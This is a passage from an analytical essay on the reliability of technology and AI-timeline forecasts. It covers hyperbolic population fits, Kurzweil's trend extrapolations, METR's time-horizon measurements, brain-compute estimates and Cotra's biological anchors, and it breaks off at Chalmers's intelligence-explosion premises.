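### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to estimates covering about two thousand years:

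N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The three researchers explained the growth by proposing that people who can communicate and cooperate through technology overcome obstacles together, so a larger population should grow faster.

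| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For thirty years the formula underestimated world population. Thorstad notes that the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 4 billion in 1975. In both 1975 and 1990, it was slightly larger than the formula predicted. The prediction was too high by an eighth for 2000 and by a factor of more than three for 2020. For one year before the forecast date, the formula gave 179 billion. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

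The growth rate would have revealed the failure much earlier than total population did. In 1990 the formula required population to grow by 2.7 percent a year. The real rate had peaked at around 2 percent in the late 1960s and had been falling since, because women were having fewer children. The formula had no term for births or the reasons people have them, and two thousand years of data could not make up for that. Evaluators can apply a similar test to any singularity forecast that depends on acceleration. Such a forecast implies a doubling time for each coming year, which they can check long before the quantity itself departs noticeably from the forecast.

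In 2019, United Nations demographers projected that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Their method accounts for births, deaths and ages, so it can at least reflect the change that ended the old trend.

### Short records and chosen data

The population forecasters had plenty of data, but others have extrapolated from only two data points. Nordmann gives the example of devices that let a person send signals to a computer by thought. In 2002 people could transmit 2 bits a minute this way, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts argued that if this rate of progress continued, brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

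The result depends on what "this rate" means. An exponential through the two points multiplies the speed by twenty every four years and gives about 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020. A straight line adds 9.5 bits a minute each year and gives 173. Both fit the two points perfectly, but their 2020 values differ by a factor of about eight thousand. At eight bits a letter, ordinary speech carries something like 6,000 bits a minute, so the exponential passes it in about 2013 and the straight line is still far below it in 2020. Neither gives the advertised date.

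Nordmann's own objection is that sending each bit took far more concentration than speaking does, and that removing this limit would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts relate to physical processes in the brain. The two measurements don't show how soon neuroscientists would acquire that knowledge.

Even with a longer record, a forecaster can choose which part to use. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were "adding almost a half a year every year" to human life expectancy, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year every year. After that, a person's remaining life expectancy would rise as they aged. Luu found that American life expectancy was rising by 0.2 years a year, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The world figure was 0.3, but much of that came from poorer countries catching up as fewer people died young, which is little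 evidence of how far the longest lives can be extended.

Kurzweil's half-year annual gain in life expectancy had to double once to reach a full year within a decade. Starting from 0.2 years and doubling every ten years, the gain would have reached a full year in about 2024, and starting from 0.1, in about 2034. Both dates assume the doubling, but Luu plotted life expectancy from 1950 onwards and found roughly linear growth that tended to slow down, so there was no exponential to extend. The latest version of Kurzweil's forecast that Luu found, from 2016, gives 2029, eighteen years later than the date promised fifteen years earlier.

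Luu makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's "double" exponential for computing. Kurzweil plotted points from the silicon era along with one from long before it, and fitted what looks to Luu like a cubic curve. A cubic that bends down to meet a single low point in the past will tend to bend upwards in the future. The prediction for silicon therefore depends largely on one point from a different technology. This objection weakens Kurzweil's projection more than his account of the past, since the long-run studies that Farmer and Lafond cite also found that computing had sped up.

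Critics also choose their data selectively. Nordmann argues that technological progress has slowed by comparing his own lifetime with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made far less difference. One reader responded with a list of several dozen inventions since about 1957, from medical scanners to container shipping. The one number Nordmann offers is an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during his grandmother's lifetime. But after a few falls of that size, so few deaths would remain that further falls would make little difference, so a smaller later decline is poor evidence that progress in general slowed.

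### What held the chip curve up

Kurzweil's chart has many points, and those from the silicon era lie close to the line. But the chart doesn't show why the line was straight, and in the early 2000s one of the reasons was about to disappear.

For decades, shrinking a transistor made it faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former size. Its area falls to about half, and its capacitance, the charge it has to move for a given voltage, falls to 0.7. Engineers could also lower the voltage to 0.7 of its former value and switch the transistor 1/0.7 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or about half. Because power and area fall by the same proportion, the chip produces the same heat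 per square millimetre.

By the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors had begun to leak too much current. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor used as much power as the old one in half the area, so each generation would have doubled the heat from the same area of chip. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at a few billion cycles per second. Transistors kept shrinking, but single processors no longer sped up as quickly as before.

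Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers expected this and that lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes while Kurzweil was predicting double exponential growth. Engineers also knew that scaling had recently looked faster than exponential because companies were competing to beat an official industry road map based on Moore's law, and nobody expected them to beat it for long. This is one person's recollection, but the physics was publicly known.

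Kurzweil's measure, calculations per dollar, held up better than clock speed when Dennard scaling ended. Someone who understood Dennard scaling could have predicted that clock speed would be the one to falter. Chipmakers kept calculations per dollar rising by putting many processors on one chip, which suits the arithmetic behind modern AI. However, the doubling time did not shrink in the way Kurzweil's double exponential required.

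### Fifty-three technologies

Past trends can sometimes be extrapolated. Farmer and Lafond measured how far off simple extrapolation has been, using cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 technologies with a statistically significant fall in cost. Costs fell by an average of about 57 percent a year for DNA sequencing, 39 percent for transistors, 10 percent for solar panels and 2 percent for American milk.

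Farmer and Lafond then put themselves in the position of a forecaster in some past year who knows only the last six years of costs. The forecaster works out the average yearly change and assumes it will continue. They did this for every possible starting year and up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant drift plus a random shock with standard deviation K (here a measure of noise, not the ceiling of a logistic curve). Because the shocks accumulate, a bad year shifts the whole future path, whereas an ordinary fitted line assumes that costs will return to it. A forecast made τ years ahead from m yearly changes then has two sources of error. The accumulated shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, with variance K²/m, and using the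 estimate for τ years multiplies that variance by τ², which contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the log forecast = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term exceeds the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. With K = 0.2, m = 15 and τ = 30, the variance is 0.04 × 90 = 3.6. One standard deviation is about 1.9 in natural logarithms, so the true cost could easily differ from the forecast by a factor of 6.7 in either direction.

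Even this is too confident. The forecaster also has to estimate K, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is only 1.17 for m = 15, but it was 2 in their main tests, which used five yearly changes. Even with this correction, the squared errors they observed were about twice as large as the formula predicted, so they rejected the formula. Each year's shock tends to be in the same direction as the previous year's, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. The table compares the two versions for K = 0.2 and m = 15, giving one standard deviation as a factor and leaving out the correction for estimating K.

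| Years ahead | Simple formula | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 13 |

The last row goes beyond anything Farmer and Lafond tested.

For a fast-moving technology, even these large factors translate into modest errors in the date. With the noise measured for transistors, K = 0.24, the thirty-year factor is about 22. Transistor costs fell by that much in roughly six years, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 22 about the price in a given year but only about six years off on when the price would reach a given level. This is the best argument for the first link in Kurzweil's chain of reasoning, because computing hardware prices belong to a class of quantities that people have forecast decades ahead with tolerable success and known error bars.

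At the doubling time Kurzweil now reports, hardware after fifteen years would fall short of what his 2045 calculation needs by a factor of about 400,000. That is far more than one standard deviation for a technology as noisy as transistors, which is a factor of about six over the same period. To defend the date, he would have to argue that future progress will differ from the past trend, although he usually relies on that trend as evidence.

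The test has some bias in the forecaster's favour. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 improving technologies by looking at each complete series, including years that their imaginary forecaster could not have seen. This could exclude a technology whose costs fell for a while and then stalled. The thirteen technologies they excluded include nuclear power, whose costs rose. They found that at long horizons actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to show it. Every series measures the cost of making something that people already knew how to make, rather than the development of a new ability.

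Experts did not necessarily do better than the simple rule. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Other simple rules, such as Wright's law, don't help much either. Wright's law ties costs to cumulative production instead of time, so that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends checking several trend lines against one another, which is sound advice if the trends are independent.

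### METR's time horizon

The trend that AI forecasters now extend most often covers barely seven years. It tracks the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

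METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the task suite and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growing from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. Starting in February 2026, the horizon would reach that length in late 2027 at 89 days per doubling, autumn 2028 at 131 days and the middle of 2030 at seven months. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, relied on even faster growth.

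Farmer and Lafond's formula explains the trade-off between short and long windows. A short window catches a recent change of pace but gives a poor estimate of the drift, or average rate of change. The expected squared error from that poor estimate grows with the square of the time ahead. In their data, longer windows gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen years they could test. This favours the seven-month estimate unless the underlying trend changed in 2024. It may have, because AI companies began training models that year to reason at length before answering, but a new method can also produce a burst of progress that later fades.

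The individual measurements are rough as well. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, equivalent to about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. Starting from 5 hours instead of 66 delays the working-year horizon by eleven months at the same rate, still much less than the difference between the windows.

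To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by spring 2026 its suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and called any value above that unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, objected to the resulting alarm. He argues that the suite is too easy only if the threshold is 50 percent success, that it can still measure progress at 80 percent, and that all the tasks are in software. He is right that the suite can still measure progress at 80 percent, but he also says that the 80 percent curve has the same general shape. A curve with the same shape at a lower level still reaches a given target, but later.

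Another problem is the use of human working time as the unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, identifies the plot's key idea as tying a model's ability to this outside scale. The scale makes the numbers easy to interpret, but it does not establish that a task ten times as long is ten times as hard, or that going from 5 hours to 50 is as hard for a model as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The straight line could therefore bend either way.

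Once models had saturated the task suite, some forecasters estimated their horizons from general capability scores, using the relation that had held for earlier models. They were using one trend to extend another, much as Nordmann's enthusiasts did. In November 2026 METR published new measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities remain on an exponential path, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were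 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For its first six years, METR's trend was based largely on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks.

AI companies have also begun to publish how well their agents do on the companies' own research work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these records to argue that the extrapolations are far too high. After an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Naam finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates from capability scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and someone who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still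 leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also says that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extended METR trend predicts. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents went from completing 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks to completing 46 percent, and from 13 to 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. This fits METR's original seven-month doubling time, or a faster one, but does not confirm a doubling time of 89 days. Researchers presumably also give agents different work as the agents improve, so even these records may not follow a fixed set of tasks.

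## From computing power to cognitive ability

Forecasters can use a chart of computing prices to predict when a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but not what people will be able to do with them. To predict ability, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain. They needed to know how much computing a brain does, and they had to assume that once a machine could do as much, the right software would follow.

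### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job to the retina's. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

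The result depends heavily on that last multiplication. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹². He used the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. When it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it had the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

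In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He called the result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, conservatively high. It is 200 times Moravec's figure.

The most careful of the three estimates comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second. Its main method is to count the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer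 needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain.

Carlsmith also checked this range by scaling up from artificial systems that do part of the visual cortex's job, which gave him weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. He derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this question and that the people he interviewed may have favoured low figures.

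Each of these figures is an amount of computing power that would be enough given the right software. The minimum could be lower, since a machine might do the same work with less computation than the brain uses. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs about two operations for each of them to produce a fragment of a word. Writing ten fragments a second therefore takes about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At that speed the model writes faster than most people type, though it is much less able than a person at most other things.

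### What the range does to the date

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At one doubling every two years, hardware would take about 27 years to cross it. Someone could therefore agree with Kurzweil about every future chip price and still disagree with him by a generation about when hardware matches the brain.

The table starts from Carlsmith's 2020 figures for the V100, a chip often used to train neural networks, which cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ FLOP/s per thousand dollars. The table counts each of Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as one FLOP, which is only roughly right.

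| Operations per second | Whose figure | Year for $1,000, doubling every 16 months | Year for $1,000, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2025 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2035 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 2038 | 2047 |

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach his figure in the 2020s, which is consistent with the table. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023, which looks at least twelve years too early. He had assumed that the doubling time was about a year and getting shorter, and that calculations of the kind neural networks use would cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones.

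Kurzweil wrote in the same essay that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by "a relatively small number of years". This is true in his own model, where computing power grows by a factor of 100 in about six years. At one doubling every two years, the same growth takes thirteen. His dates are therefore insensitive to the brain estimate only if his fast doubling time, which is also doubtful, is correct.

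Supercomputers have already matched estimates of the brain's raw computing power, but this achieved little by itself. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011. By 2020 Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, had passed the top of Carlsmith's range. Neither machine could do a person's work, because no one had written a program that would enable it to.

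Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had promised that powerful enough hardware would immediately bring human-level intelligence. Kurzweil said in Edge's *The Singularity* that the controversial question was the software, and he allowed it until 2029. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after his date for the hardware. But he did think that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back. By his account, computers improved a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second. Once that figure began doubling every year, programs started to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. He concluded that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get better hardware. Programming methods also improved in the 1990s,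 so his history shows that more computing power helped, but not how much of the progress was due to it alone.

### Allen and Greaves on the software

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves criticised the software link. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs their argument step by step, and the steps are shortened below.

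1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists have barely begun to understand human cognition, so the first route needs a huge acceleration to succeed by 2045.
4. A copy needs more than a scan, because its builders have to know how the scanned parts behave.
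5. AI researchers are far from building an equivalent from scratch, and their progress isn't exponential.
6. A "complexity brake" slows all of this work, since every advance in understanding exposes further complexity that scientists must then explain.

Allen and Greaves therefore expected that people at the end of the century would "still be wondering if the singularity is near".

Neuroscience supplies good evidence for the brake. Carlsmith points out that biologists have had a map of the connections between a roundworm's mere 302 neurons since 1986, but at the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, but the methods found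 interesting patterns without revealing how it processes information. Jonas and Kording could already observe and change anything in the chip, so better brain scans would not solve a problem like theirs.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* (2011), raised the possibility of simulating a brain without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had compared this with simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy, which leaves out how the parts work. Their comparison is partly fair, because someone who copies a brain does need to know what each kind of cell does. But that requires less than a theory of how all the cells together produce thought. The roundworm suggests that even learning what each kind of cell does is hard.

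In his reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, Kurzweil accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of people working on a hard problem to see the next difficulty clearly but overlook how much faster their tools are getting. To show that software improves too, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example does show that software can improve quickly, but the planners could state their problem exactly and check the answer, and neither was true of human cognition.

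AI Impacts objects that Allen's claims are purely qualitative, so a reader cannot tell whether slow progress with a long way to go would bring the singularity before or after 2045. Kurzweil's claim about the growth of brain science is also purely qualitative.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil also answered Allen with an argument he had already used in a dispute with PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris. He had argued in a 2010 talk that the brain is simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome. The human genome's three billion base pairs carry six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

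Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome supplies a set of molecular tools, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. In his view, the genome is the data and the whole process of development is the program. For example, the protein RHEB has 184 amino acids, or about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting, but biologists learned what it does only by experiment, because its effects depend on several other proteins in a regulatory pathway.

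Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and that he had given a date two decades away, not one as the press reported. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain's design can contain before experience adds to it. He also pointed out that the brain's structure is repetitive, with one module of four types of neuron occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

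In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that the amount of information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions add more. The number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't measure how much work went into the operating systems and games that run on it. He added that Kurzweil had never said how much scientists now know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it.

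In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella sided mostly with Myers but found him too harsh. His main point was that no brain exists "prior to its interaction with the environment", since the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself and the language areas need to hear language. He also doubted that the repeated modules are true copies, because each has its own pattern of connections.

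The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT reproduces GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 600 lines of code. Running that code on a large body of text produces 124 million learned numbers, which take up roughly half a gigabyte. Kurzweil was right that a short description can specify something that learns, but its length is a poor guide to the complexity of the result, as Myers argued. The 600 lines also rely on other people's large software libraries, much as a genome relies on the chemistry of a living cell. Even if a program is short, no one can tell from its length how long it will take to find. Kurzweil's argument therefore weakens the claim that the brain is too complicated to imitate, but doesn't support any particular date.

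### Ability without a theory of the brain

Because scientists understood so little about the brain, Allen and Greaves inferred that human-level AI was far off. Myers expected a "long hard slog" in brain research, while Novella thought an artificial brain would come eventually but called it folly to predict how long it would take. Since about 2012, AI companies have built increasingly able systems while the brain has remained largely mysterious. The companies train these systems, a process that Carlsmith says turns computing power and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Even the builders struggle to explain what a trained network does, although they can inspect every number in it.

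Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described the pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge. Each time, search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computing, eventually overtook that approach. Sutton agreed with Allen that the contents of minds are hugely complex, but concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover that complexity instead of trying to write it down. However, he generalises from a few prominent successes and doesn't say how much computing any given ability requires.

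Two of the critics' examples turned out as Sutton would have predicted. Novella chose speech recognition to show diminishing returns, since by 2010 each small gain in accuracy required far more resources than the last. Neural networks then overcame the limits of the older method, and in 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate that matched that of professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Myers named protein folding as an unsolved first step towards simulating a brain. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Myers's actual prediction, that by 2020 no computer would derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence, still came true.

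Kurzweil was not entirely right either, because brain scanning, his preferred route to the software, was not the one that worked. But in 2001 he mentioned training large neural networks and having them read all the world's literature, which is close to what AI companies later did. He later wrote, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only route.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting the next fragment of text. The error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training, across more than seven orders of magnitude of C. Ten times the computing therefore lowered the error by about 11 percent. A company can use this curve to forecast the error of a model it has not yet trained, but not to forecast whether an 11 percent lower error will let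 the model debug a program.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In a 2024 paper, its researchers estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. They attributed more of the total improvement to added computing than to better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms improved while spending rose, so a price chart like Kurzweil's shows only one cause of the improvement.

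Training compute alone is a poor measure of a model's ability, as GPT-5 illustrates. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably used less computing to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Yet by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 scored 86 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 71 percent for GPT-4.5. Someone who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training GPT-5 to reason at length. GPT-5 also does more computing while it answers, so the comparison doesn't show that ability has become independent of computing.

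In 2020 Carlsmith listed three tasks that a human brain can do, and they are a fair test of AI progress. The first was to solve a complex software problem within an hour. According to METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of software tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours. The second was to get a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The third was to review a paper for the journal *Nature* as well as an average reviewer, which requires the kind of judgement at which METR found models were still weak.

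These results refute the premise that useful general software can't be built before there is a science of cognition, but they don't refute Allen and Greaves's conclusion, which was about a singularity by 2045. More training may not supply the abilities that are still missing.

### Biological anchors

If training produces ability, a forecaster needs to know how much computing it takes to train a human-level system, and comparing the hardware with a brain does not provide that figure. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this distinction between running a system and training it. The forecast became known as "biological anchors" because she used facts about biology to estimate how much computing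 the training would need.

Cotra wanted to date "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains her method. She took an estimate of the brain's computing and asked how much it would cost, in operations, to train a neural network that does the same amount. She then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and growing budgets, and looked for the year in which someone could afford the training. If R is the computing required with today's algorithms, C is the largest amount anyone can now afford, and s, h and a are the yearly growth factors for spending, hardware per dollar and algorithms, then

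years to wait = log(R/C) / log(s × h × a).

Cotra estimated R in several ways, which she called anchors. In her "lifetime" anchor, training takes as much computing as a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. In her "evolution" anchor, training has to repeat all the computing that nervous systems have done since they first appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to several anchors between these two, which combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about training neural networks. Overall, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

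Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lifetime figure, yet the model could complete only software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Either current methods produce less learning per operation than a child achieves, or Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is too low, or a model learns much less from text than a child learns from experience.

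Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it largely as a dialogue with invented versions of earlier forecasters, starting with a Moravec who promises strong AI in about 2010. (The real Moravec recalls predicting only that brain-level hardware would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030.) Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computing in different ways, so the amount a brain needs is no guide to how much an AI system needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computing required depends on which algorithms people know, so nobody can say what R is until someone knows how to build the system.

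Cotra's defenders answered that her model gives a rough upper limit on the date. If today's crude methods would work with enough computing, a better idea could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable use of the model, but it supports a claim that something will probably happen by a certain date, and readers mostly remembered the median of 2052. It also assumes that today's methods would work with enough computing, which critics of the software link dispute.

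In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged the forecast's premises impressively accurate but its date about twenty years too late. He attributed the error to algorithmic progress, in a passage that a reader quotes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Her figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task, and later researchers found that the pace of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

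An error of that size is enough to make the forecast date unreliable. Suppose that training requires ten billion times as much computation as anyone can now afford, and that higher spending and better hardware together double the affordable amount every year. The wait is then 24 years if algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, but 13 years if they improve by 200 percent a year.

"Twenty years too late" is a comparison with other forecasts, though, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. So far, people have been able to check Cotra's growth rates but not her values for R. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* similarly argues that the requirement was always the hard part to estimate, and that averaging several plausible guesses does not produce knowledge. It gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological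 estimates with his own estimate of the computing that AGI needs. His estimate may well be better than hers, but it is still one person's judgement of a quantity that nobody has been able to measure.

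## Whether self-improving AI would accelerate

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open whether successive improvements would get larger or come sooner, and growth accelerates only if they do. The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

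### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than anyone. "AI++" exceeds the cleverest person by at least as wide a margin as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

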